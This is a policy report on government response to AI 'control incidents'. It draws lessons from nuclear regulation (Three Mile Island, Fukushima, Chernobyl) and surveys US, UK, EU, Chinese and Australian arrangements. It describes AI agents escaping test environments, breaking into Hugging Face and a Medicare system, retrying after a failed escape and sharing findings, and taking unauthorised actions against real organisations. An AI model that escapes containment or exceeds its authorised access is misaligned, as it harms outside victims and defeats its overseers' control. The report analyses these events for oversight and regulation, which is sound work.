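The first US nuclear safety regulator also had to promote the industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the way to commercial nuclear power, gave both jobs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The NRC's *History* describes how the AEC tried to protect the public without setting requirements so strict that they would hold the industry back. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics accused the AEC of being too lax about radiation limits, reactor safety and plant siting.

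By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promoting it and regulating it belonged in different agencies. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law splitting the AEC. The NRC and a separate energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, the official history of the split (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

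A government that put AI incident response in a department responsible for AI investment would repeat the AEC's arrangement. NAIAC's 2023 proposal came close to this, because it would have had the Commerce Department lead.

### Three Mile Island

The new regulator was four years old when it faced its first major accident. At about 4am on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. No instrument measured the water level around the core. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

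The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average extra dose for the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The containment building performed better than the official response. When the company running the plant called the NRC's regional office shortly after 7am, an answering service took the call, and staff got the message when the office opened about 40 minutes later. Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation around 56 hours after the accident began, by Ortega's count.

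The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* finds that separating the regulator from the promoter had not been enough. It quotes one of the NRC's own commissioners, who called the agency "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry", and concludes that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected overall safety. The NRC could label a problem that affected several plants "generic" and license the next plant without solving it. *Three Mile Island*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, adds that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

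Many of the tools that people now want to borrow for AI date from the aftermath of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's resident inspector programme was first authorised in 1977, but after the accident the NRC expanded it to every site. It also opened an operations centre staffed day and night. A rule that took effect on 29 February 1980 gave plants one hour to report a significant event by telephone (NRC, 1980). Operators began holding several drills a year, some with state and local agencies. The industry also founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which companies had reason to support because an accident at any plant would damage all of them.

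The failures of 2026 resemble those at Three Mile Island. OpenAI's staff also misread alarms, and the company's report to Services Australia also went to an address that nobody was watching. A government could fix the second problem by setting up a staffed telephone line within weeks, and it would not need a licensing system to do so.

### Fukushima

Japan kept nuclear promotion and regulation together for decades after the United States had separated them. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

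A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. Regulators and the operator, TEPCO, had both known the plant was vulnerable to a large tsunami, and the commission blamed their failure to act on collusion between them and the government. Japan abolished its nuclear safety agency and opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority that September. The law restricted officials from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, since an inspector who hopes to return to the economy ministry has a reason to go easy on the industry it promotes.

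The emergency response failed too. Officials were supposed to coordinate it from a centre about five kilometres from the plant, but they had to abandon the building because it lacked protection against radiation. The prime minister's office intervened directly with TEPCO, and the parliamentary commission criticised this intervention for confusing the chain of command. Many residents heard about the accident only when the authorities told them to leave. The evacuation also did great harm, especially to elderly people and hospital patients, and Fukushima prefecture has attributed more than 2,000 deaths to it and its aftermath.

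AI responders could easily make the same mistake as that centre's planners. If their email, telephones and logs run on cloud services that they may have to isolate, they need another way to work.

### Telling other countries

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States signed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it came into force on 27 October. A government that joins must promptly tell other countries about an accident whose radiation could cross the border and affect their safety. It can do so directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must give the accident's time, place and nature.

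Under a similar treaty on AI, Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach sooner, but only if the US government had known about it. If OpenAI had been under the NRC's four-hour rule for events reported to another government agency, its email to Services Australia on 10 September would have obliged it to call an American regulator the same day. The treaty would then have obliged the United States to tell Canberra, and the prime minister's office could have known within a day instead of nine. Neither rule would have shortened the months that passed before OpenAI sent that email.

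*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Customary law already requires states to take reasonable care to prevent cross-border harm and to warn countries that may be affected, but Chesterman notes that a warning may not be enough to avert a catastrophe. He suggests a further rule that every AI system's actions must be traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. This rule would have helped Hugging Face more than a notification treaty, because for several days nobody knew which government to notify.

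The IAEA came out of a bargain in which countries gained access to civilian nuclear technology and accepted inspections to ensure that they did not use it for weapons. Chesterman doubts that the conditions for such a bargain exist in AI, because both the United States and China are wary of outside constraint. The 1986 convention required much less of governments, which is probably why they could agree on it in five months.

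### The case for copying the model

Nuclear rules would have created several chances to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. One of ONR's standard conditions covers experiments on existing plant, so an equivalent could have required OpenAI to justify running a hacking test with safeguards switched off. OpenAI would have had to report the failed escape on 8 May within hours, as a fault in a safety system. A resident inspector could have questioned the decision to continue after the alarm on 27 June. After the second alarm, on 5 July, OpenAI might have needed an outsider's consent to resume.

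An inspector might have agreed with OpenAI each time. The NRC had plenty of access before Three Mile Island and still underrated the problems it found, and one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests went wrong in 2026. But inspectors would at least have compared OpenAI's alarms with those at other developers, which no company can do for itself.

Ortega gives a different reason for copying the nuclear model. He classes nuclear power, aviation, research on dangerous pathogens and frontier AI as "security-critical" because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people within months. For nuclear power he cites a 1975 study for the NRC, which put the worst case at about 3,000 early deaths and 60,000 later deaths from cancer. Severity is a good reason to regulate something, but it is little help in deciding how. Aviation and nuclear power are both in Ortega's group, yet aviation regulators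 license thousands of aircraft of the same design, while nuclear regulators examine each site separately.

The most detailed attempt to apply British nuclear practice to AI is *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, where TAI stands for "transformative AI". It was written in 2019 as a personal project and posted online in 2022 under the heading "Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety". It recommends that government recognise the risk, make somebody responsible for it, fund research, record and share incidents, regulate, plan for resilience, and protect AI companies from theft.

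The proposed regulator would consist of technical experts who are independent of ministers and report to Parliament. A levy on the industry would fund it if the burden was not too great. The regulator would set broad goals and let companies decide how to meet them. Inspectors would check random samples of projects and code, and companies would need advance permission only in specified extreme cases. Inspectors could enter premises, seize evidence and take a company to court, but would rarely need to use these powers. The author estimated that at British nuclear sites a quick conversation is enough about 90% of the time.

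The paper also makes a good argument for making one regulator responsible for both minor and serious risks. ONR handles ordinary workplace safety at nuclear sites as well as reactor safety, so its inspectors can treat careless housekeeping as a warning about the reactor. An AI regulator that handled only catastrophic risks would have few events to learn from. If it also dealt with problems such as sloppy access controls, it would have a better idea of which developer's AI was likely to escape next.

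By 2022 the author had turned against much of this. In notes added to the text, the author called the paper an interesting exercise that falls short of proper policy research. The author had become "very cautious" about public funding for AI safety research, which might also speed up the development of more powerful systems, and worried that security clearances for AI staff could intensify a race between countries. Incident sharing was now "a nice to have but not a key ask". The author was still "very very keen" on regulation, and imagined skilled officials who would do little in normal times but could "pull the plug" in an emergency.

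The incidents of 2026 support the author's original view of incident sharing better than the later one. Officials cannot shut down a system over an incident they have not heard about, and nobody told them about the Medicare breach for 83 days. The nuclear system also offers little support for a mostly idle regulator. The NRC can act quickly in an emergency because its inspectors already know the plant and its managers.

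### Sites that officials can count, and models that anyone can copy

Great Britain has about three dozen licensed nuclear sites, including power stations that closed long ago, and ONR's guide shows them all on a one-page map. Reactors stay in one place, and their fuel is difficult to make, heavy to move and easy to detect.

A trained model is a large file that anyone who has it can copy. If a developer publishes a model, or a thief takes it, there may soon be copies in dozens of countries, and a licence attached to the model would then bind only the people who chose to obey it.

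The best reply is that a regulator can license the data centres where frontier models are trained. Like nuclear plants, these are large and few. Each holds tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, draws as much electricity as a town and takes a year or longer to build. The most serious incidents of 2026 began with agents running on computers that the agents' developer owned or rented. A licence could require the operator to keep logs, answer the phone at any hour and be able to isolate machines without wiping them. These conditions would help a response body even if nobody understood the model involved.

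The reply works for training and for big internal tests, but less well after that. Running a single copy of a model takes only a tiny fraction of the machines that trained it, so it can run in an ordinary data centre or a university basement. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so a threshold set at the size of today's largest sites would gradually cover a smaller share of the models that matter. An agent that had copied itself to small rented servers in ten countries would be almost entirely outside the system.

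Most countries also have no frontier developer to inspect. The British regulator could visit data centres in Britain, but an agent tested in California could still break into an NHS computer. Countries without large AI developers would need rights to information from the countries that have them, which is one reason to pair any licensing system with a notification treaty.

### Settled physics and puzzling behaviour

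Engineers can calculate how a reactor will respond if a pump stops, but nobody can calculate how an AI agent will respond to a new task. A safety case for AI therefore has to rely heavily on tests, and the agent may meet situations that the tests didn't cover.

Nuclear safety has never depended on predicting everything, though. The operators at Three Mile Island did not understand what their reactor was doing, even though the physics was settled, and the American rules on notification allow for conditions that nobody has analysed. Engineers cope with uncertainty through "defence in depth", using several independent barriers so that one can fail without causing a disaster. The 2019 paper describes a bomber that lost a wing over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed, but the sixth prevented it from detonating.

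AI developers can build barriers too, but an agent, unlike a stuck valve, may search for a way through them. OpenAI's agents tried again after a failed escape and exchanged messages about what they had found. Suppose a system has six barriers, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all six will fail together one time in a million. But if an agent that defeats the first barrier has an even chance of defeating each of the other five, the chance of a complete failure rises to one in 320.

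An AI safety case should claim less about the agent and more about its surroundings. An inspector can physically check that a test has no connection to the internet, whereas it is very hard to support a claim that a model will not try to escape. This approach is limited to isolated tests, and most customers want agents that can use the internet.

### Slow reactors and fast releases

The NRC took about three and a half years to review the first small reactor design from the American company NuScale, finishing in August 2020. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period. If a regulator took that long to review each version, it would approve models that the developer had already replaced.

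ONR's system is more flexible than this comparison suggests, because its licence covers an organisation on a site, not just a design. Once ONR has approved the operator's procedures for making changes, it doesn't have to approve every change itself. An AI regulator could similarly examine how a developer tests models, limits their access and responds to alarms, and require the developer to get its consent only for specified steps, such as connecting a model to the internet for the first time or removing a model's safeguards for a test.

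The weakness is that AI developers rewrite the tools, the monitoring and the test environment as well as changing the AI model, often with AI agents doing the work. In Anthropic's four cases, a mistake in setting up a test turned a simulation into a real attack. An inspector who visited once a quarter would probably have missed the mistake. Resident inspectors with access to live logs would have a better chance, and would be affordable because there are so few frontier developers. Ten inspectors at each of six companies would be 60 people. It would be harder to find enough people who understood the systems and did not want to work for the companies than to pay them.

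### Measurable radiation and disputed harm

Officials can easily measure radiation with a cheap instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Nothing comparable exists for an AI agent's behaviour. Two experts could read the same log and disagree about whether the agent had tried to deceive anyone.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because measuring a radiation dose doesn't establish how much harm it does. The NRC's history describes the danger of low doses as an open and often controversial scientific question, and the agency's radiation standards as "perpetual sources of debate". Regulators still set limits, with a margin for safety.

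Nuclear regulators also avoided many disputes by choosing triggers that don't depend on harm. It is hard to dispute whether an emergency shutdown happened, and an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a computer is similarly clear. Slow changes, such as a model becoming steadily more willing to work around restrictions, would still require judgement.

### Costs and incumbents

The main criticism of nuclear regulation is that it made plants too expensive to build. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues in *TMI Lessons* that the reforms after Three Mile Island reorganised the agency without giving it any reason to care about cheap, clean electricity. A regulator gets the blame for an accident but not for a power station that is never built. Similarly, an AI regulator would hear much more about one dangerous release than about a useful medical tool that arrived a year late.

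Licensing is expensive. NuScale has said that it spent more than $500 million preparing its application. After Fukushima, Japan ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015 while operators worked to satisfy the new regulator, and the country had to import more fossil fuel. The British government set up a taskforce on nuclear regulation, which recommended wide-ranging changes in November 2025. The British regulator, ONR, accepts that it can become more efficient.

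It is much harder to say how much of a reactor's cost comes from licensing. Construction costs rose steeply in the United States but appear to have fallen over several decades in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. Korean companies built the same few designs repeatedly, while American companies kept changing theirs, sometimes because the rules had changed during construction. This suggests that changing the rules raises costs more than requiring a licence does. That would be a problem for an AI regulator, which would have to revise its rules often because the technology changes so fast.

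The charge that regulation would favour incumbents is also plausible. The 2019 paper concedes that big companies may like regulation because it keeps smaller ones out. A frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on training could easily pay for a $50 million licence application, but a start-up with $20 million could not. Large developers would also supply most of the experts who write the rules, as the nuclear industry did.

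A high threshold would partly solve this problem. If only companies training the largest models needed a licence, every applicant would already be rich, and a start-up building on somebody else's model would be exempt. The paper suggests lighter rules for small-scale innovation for the same reason. But a company just below the threshold would face a large bill if it crossed it, so it might stay below or move its training abroad. An AI developer can serve Britain from Texas, which a nuclear operator can't do because a reactor has to be near its customers.

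Some parts of the nuclear model are cheap enough to avoid most of these problems. Telephoning the regulator within hours of an incident, rehearsing an emergency plan and allowing inspections would cost a small developer little compared with getting a full licence. Permission in advance is the expensive part, so a legislature could require it only for a few dangerous activities, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, and apply that rule to companies of any size.

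## Which government bodies would respond today?

If a developer found one of its AI agents inside a hospital's computers in early December 2026, the developer could call officials in Washington, London, Brussels, Beijing or Canberra, but would be unlikely to reach a body whose main job was to lead the response. The table summarises who would hear about the incident, who would take charge, and who could force a company to act.

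| | Who is told | Who takes charge | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | California by law, and New York from January 2027, if the incident is serious enough; federal agencies if the developer chooses | No named lead for AI incidents | Mainly prosecutors and courts, usually afterwards |
| United Kingdom | AISI or the NCSC, if the developer chooses | Still under discussion; ministers in a national emergency | Regulators and ministers, if the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill passes |
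| European Union | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National governments | The European Commission |
| China | Regulators | The company first, then the state's emergency system | Central regulators |
| Australia | Cyber agencies, if the developer chooses | The cybersecurity minister, if the incident looks like a cyber incident | Ministers, under a critical infrastructure law that may not cover AI computing |

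### United States

At least six American bodies could help respond, and half of them date from July 2026 or later. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), the Trump administration let AI companies operate fairly freely until June, when the president issued an executive order on AI security and a memorandum on national security. The order's stated policy is to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). Most of what the federal government has set up since then also relies on companies' co-operation.

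| Body | Its normal work | What it could add in a control incident |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Tests AI models and develops standards for agents | An explanation of how the model behaves |
| CISA | Protects civilian infrastructure from cyberattack | Help for victims and warnings to others |
| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Works with companies to protect AI systems from foreign threats | Intelligence on whether a foreign state was involved |
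| Coordination group of AI developers and essential services | Shares software flaws that AI systems have found | A warning about the flaw the agent used |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates AI policy for the president | A decision on which agency leads |
| Justice Department task force | Coordinates prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI | Legal power to obtain evidence |

CISA, the NSA and CAISI, which is part of NIST, already work together and wrote October's voluntary practices on control incidents. Their skills complement each other, but they belong to three departments and none can give the others orders. President Obama dealt with this problem for major cyberattacks in 2016 by assigning roles in advance. The FBI would pursue the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security would help the victim and the intelligence director's office would supply intelligence. The US government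 has announced no equivalent for control incidents, which may involve no attacker for the FBI to pursue.

The number of incidents could also be a problem, because someone would have to decide which ones needed a response that day. Johnson reports that Google and Meta disclosed escapes from test environments as well, and that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands more may have happened over the summer.

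The AI and cybersecurity coordination group announced in July focuses narrowly on software flaws. It was created because AI models can now find flaws faster than software owners can fix them, and criminals could use the same models. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, developers and providers of essential services will share the flaws they discover and avoid duplicating work. Trump told the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Pentagon and the NSA to set up the group. CISA, which has the closest links to hospitals and power companies, is not among them.

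The group could still be useful in a control incident. If an agent had got into one hospital through an unknown flaw, the group could warn every other hospital that uses the same software, but it would do nothing about the agent itself.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced this task force on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members as Clayton, who chairs it; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their instructions are to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The Atomic Energy Commission also combined promotion with protection, and the combination worked badly.

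The charter the force adopted on 15 October gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. If it works, the system could become the single federal contact point that developers lack. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed in September. The force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, whose three topics include "model control and accountability".

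The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but their first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Trump has called the September accord "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court.

According to Stan, the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This was an easy case for the White House, because the applications presumably went to the government, which could cancel them itself. An incident like July's would be much harder. Someone would have to stay in contact with a developer, a victim and several online services for days, and all four leaders have other full-time jobs. The force's most useful contribution would probably be to choose a lead agency beforehand.

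#### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche created a separate Super Intelligence Task Force by memorandum on 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. Dirty Static's *Government Renames AI, Launches Task Force* (2026), an online magazine article that draws heavily on other outlets' reporting, lists six duties:

- organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
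- resolve overlaps between investigations
- recommend priorities for enforcement
- act as the main contact for the Super Intelligence Force
- take over an older litigation unit and coordinate civil lawsuits
- write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge companies' controls

The task force includes the FBI and several of the department's legal divisions. Its lawyers can ask courts for search warrants and subpoenas, so they have a much better chance than CAISSI of getting logs from an unwilling developer. But a criminal investigation is a poor way to handle an emergency, because a company that fears prosecution will bring in its own lawyers, who may tell the engineers to say as little as possible.

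Existing law is also poorly suited to these incidents. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. The department announced no new offence. Its guidance on companies' controls may therefore matter more, because prosecutors could ask whether a developer had taken reasonable precautions.

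Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, set up the older litigation unit in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. It is an awkward addition because California and New York have the only American laws that require frontier developers to report serious AI incidents. One office could therefore investigate an incident while trying to overturn the law under which it was reported. Zhang and colleagues note that only Congress can generally override such state laws. Until it does, a state emergency office may learn about a serious control incident before the federal government does.

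### United Kingdom

A developer in Britain has no general duty to report a control incident, so reporting one would generally be voluntary. A developer that chose to do so would probably call AISI, which knows the developers, or the NCSC, which knows the likely victims.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly tests models, and in October its scientists were evaluating the newest ones after working with developers and the US government. It has also dealt with an emergency of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July, during a hacking exercise with open internet access. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI published an account a week later. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action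 against real people or organisations.

AISI's response was much faster than OpenAI's in July, but AISI had the advantage of running the test itself. It had the logs and could switch off the agents without asking anybody. If a company had been running them, AISI could only have offered advice.

AISI and the NCSC are now working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan's September statement places the £115 million for the new capability and the biosecurity programme in the Defence Investment Plan. The Ministry of Defence might therefore end up running the capability, though the funding doesn't settle this. Military control would bring the same problems of secrecy that the NCSC has as part of GCHQ.

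#### The Prime Minister's committee and taskforce

Two more bodies report to the top of government. The Cabinet Office says the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads wider work on AI's risks and opportunities. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which Andy Burnham will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who make decisions for the whole government. This one could decide whether AISI, the NCSC or a new unit should lead, and secure the funding. The committee would be too slow to make that decision during an incident.

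The committee's job is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Ministers have to weigh economic benefits against safety, and a Cabinet committee is a reasonable place to do it, but the officials who take reports of incidents should not have to make the same trade-off.

Burnham's response to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, shows how he handles an urgent case. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He ordered an investigation into the cause, asked the department for an expert-led review, and asked the head of the civil service to review every department's defences. If a developer's test agent had been responsible instead, the investigators would have needed the developer's logs as well as the department's.

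The NCSC is also getting busier. Burnham told a committee of MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Staff dealing with a surge of ordinary attacks would have less time for an unfamiliar incident at a developer.

#### AISI's letter of 29 November

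Burnham read the same MPs two passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which he had received the day before from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The directors wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it is highly uncertain how far the process will go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without any human involvement.

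In the second passage, which also appears in Byrne's transcript, the directors warned that if development continues as it is, AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

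This is a cautious judgement from people who test the models, and they again said they were highly uncertain. But it weakens the most reassuring argument in Narayan's September statement, that existing security advice would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. Even if that is true, the same advice may not prevent the next ones. If AISI is right, more incidents will get past the precautions, and a response body will have less time to deal with each one.

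Burnham responded with four "guardrails" for other countries to discuss: human control, openness about risks with quick reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He suggested the independent experts might work inside AI companies, like the NRC's resident inspectors. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The Budget also added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gave no figure for incident response.

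### European Union

The EU has the clearest rules on who should be told, at least for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must already report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Act has a separate reporting system for AI used for purposes classed as "high-risk". If an agent built on a powerful model caused harm in a hospital, two companies might have to report the same incident through different channels.

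Two details of the EU's code of practice would help a response body. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to delay. Providers must also define risk levels, including at least one that today's models can't reach, and estimate when their models might pass the highest level. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gives authorities time to plan. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way.

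The EU's AI Office is mainly a regulator. If an AI agent broke into hospital computer systems in France and Germany, the two countries' cyber agencies would handle the intrusions and their governments would run the response to any wider emergency. National agencies coordinate on large cyberattacks through an EU network, but someone at the AI Office would have to tell the network what a developer had reported. If the developer took the full five days allowed for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, there would be little time left to stop a fast-moving agent.

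The Commission has strong powers to compel companies, and it may soon use them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think a research exemption in the AI Act covers such tests.

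The investigations could settle whether the exemption covers internal tests, and that matters more to the EU's response system than any fine. If it does, the AI Office might have no right to be told about the kind of incident that has actually happened.

### China

China has gone further than the other four in writing AI into its plans for national emergencies. Since the early 2000s, it has used one national framework to assign responsibilities and mobilise people and equipment in a disaster. In February 2025, it put AI security on a list of dangers that need monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should have systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

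The September 2025 guidelines apply the emergency system's four phases to companies that provide generative AI.

| Phase | What a provider should do | What Zhang and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparation before an emergency | Safety measures tied to dangerous abilities; a direct channel between developers and the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, including what goes into and comes out of its models | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; checks by cloud providers for AI systems copying themselves |
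| Response and rescue | Act quickly to deal with the emergency | Suspend or restrict access to a dangerous model, including inside the company |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess its own response | Investigations that look for failures without blaming individuals; regular exercises |

The guidelines are advisory, but some related rules are binding. Providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues add that Chinese rules require incident reporting.

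OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, was an early test of these arrangements. It became popular in China in early 2026, and technology companies and local governments started using it widely. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or important production data. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that poor configuration or a malicious takeover could lead to unauthorised actions. Central regulators then restricted the agent's use at state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. An industry alliance advised organisations to monitor it for abnormal behaviour in real time and be ready to shut it down.

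The regulators acted quickly, and they could compel the organisations that mattered most because the state owned or ran them. The product was also public, so anyone could examine it. A problem in a private developer's internal test would be much harder to notice, and the rules on public services would not obviously apply to it.

Zhang and colleagues found that measures to reduce the risk of catastrophe during research and development were still underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, and they want every frontier developer to publish a policy committing it to particular safeguards when its models reach particular abilities. Voluntary promises have not been enough. None of the three Chinese companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies had done so, though the same was true of eight of the 20 signatories worldwide. A separate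 survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

Most of this concerns prevention. Zhang and colleagues write that they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in "fire escapes", and their suggestions for the response phase are brief. They do not say which official would take charge if a developer, a cloud provider and a victim disagreed. China's general emergency system may cover that, but officials have not yet shown publicly how it would work if an AI agent escaped.

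### Australia

Under the Australian crisis framework that Open Forum described in April 2026, the cybersecurity minister leads the response if officials treat an incident as a cyber incident, but otherwise no minister clearly leads. The Medicare breach in September showed that officials can be slow to recognise even an intrusion.

In a crisis, Australia's National Coordination Mechanism brings together governments, companies and other organisations that can help. It works well with power and telecommunications companies partly because officials meet them regularly through other networks. Most AI developers, data centre operators and safety researchers have had little contact with the emergency system, so officials might meet them for the first time during an incident.

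The emergency assistance arrangements in Australia's critical infrastructure law may cover a hospital that an AI agent has entered but not the machines running the agent. The government's planned reporting law and regulator could settle who is told about an incident and who can demand answers. Until Parliament passes the legislation, due in 2027, ministers will have to rely on the cyber arrangements and on companies' goodwill.

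### Readiness in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how well 24 countries have prepared for risks from advanced AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from two Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included AI companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

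The team used 22 indicators in six areas: institutions, technical safety, compliance, monitoring and response, accountability, and international co-operation. It gave each country one of five grades on each indicator, using information public by 31 August 2026. The top two grades mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements". Thirteen of the countries have high incomes, eight have upper-middle incomes and three are poorer. The assessment excludes military AI.

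| Arrangement | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents, coordinating, recovering and reviewing | About 40% |
| Managing agents' permissions and tracing who is responsible | About a third |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and exercising together | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
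| Limiting what AI systems can do once deployed | About a fifth |

About ten of the 24 countries did well on incident response, but only about six did well on reporting. Without a reporting system, a response team relies on someone choosing to tell it about an incident. High-income countries were better prepared overall, although countries with similar total scores often had different strengths.

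These scores measure published arrangements, which may not work in practice. By the end of August, Australia had published a crisis framework, a cyber response plan and a national AI plan that included a commitment to deal with AI incidents. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unopened for almost 36 hours. Scorers could not have found this weakness by reading the plans, but a single test email might have revealed it.

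Public documents can also make a government look less prepared than it is. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House chose not to publish its framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier AI. Intelligence agencies may have response plans that are never made public. However, secrecy can hinder an emergency response, because companies cannot follow procedures they haven't been shown.

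The response indicator is also very broad. It combines emergency action with recovery and later review, and covers incidents such as deepfake fraud as well as uninstructed behaviour by agents. A country could score well by being good at removing fake videos, so 40% is probably too high an estimate of the share of countries that could handle a control incident. The deadline for evidence also came before the American task forces, Britain's joint work on agents and Australia's review, so the figures best describe how prepared governments were when the first serious incidents happened.

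### Gaps that several governments share

The most common gap is that nobody has been named to take charge when an incident involves several companies. The United States has many relevant agencies but has not announced a lead, the UK government is still discussing the question, and the EU leaves emergencies to its member states. Australia has a lead only if officials decide that the event is a cyber incident. China has the most developed plan, but its AI guidelines concentrate on what each provider should do. In all of these places, a duty officer could waste hours working out who should handle the incident.

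Current laws also cover internal testing poorly. All of the summer incidents that Narayan described to Parliament began in testing or development, but many governments wrote their rules with released products in mind. Chinese assessments focus on public services, and the EU may have exempted research. American state laws cover some internal use but set a high threshold for harm. A developer could comply with all of these laws without telling anyone that its test agents had been on the open internet for a weekend.

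The people who understand an AI model tend to lack authority over its developer. AISI and CAISI can test models, but prosecutors, regulators and ministers have most of the power to demand evidence. The two groups can work together during an incident if they have agreed beforehand how to do so. Otherwise, a regulator may demand the wrong logs, or an evaluator may ask for the right ones but be unable to make the developer provide them.

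Finally, few countries have a routine way to warn one another. The code that sets the EU's deadlines, the two American state laws and the British Bill all deal mainly with reporting to authorities at home. In July 2026, the chair of a large AI conference in Shanghai called for international crisis-management mechanisms, and 29 countries agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization there. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, with quick reporting of incidents as one of its principles. Neither initiative has yet set up contacts that would let a duty officer in Canberra, for example, call someone in California.

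## Who should investigate, and how independent should they be?

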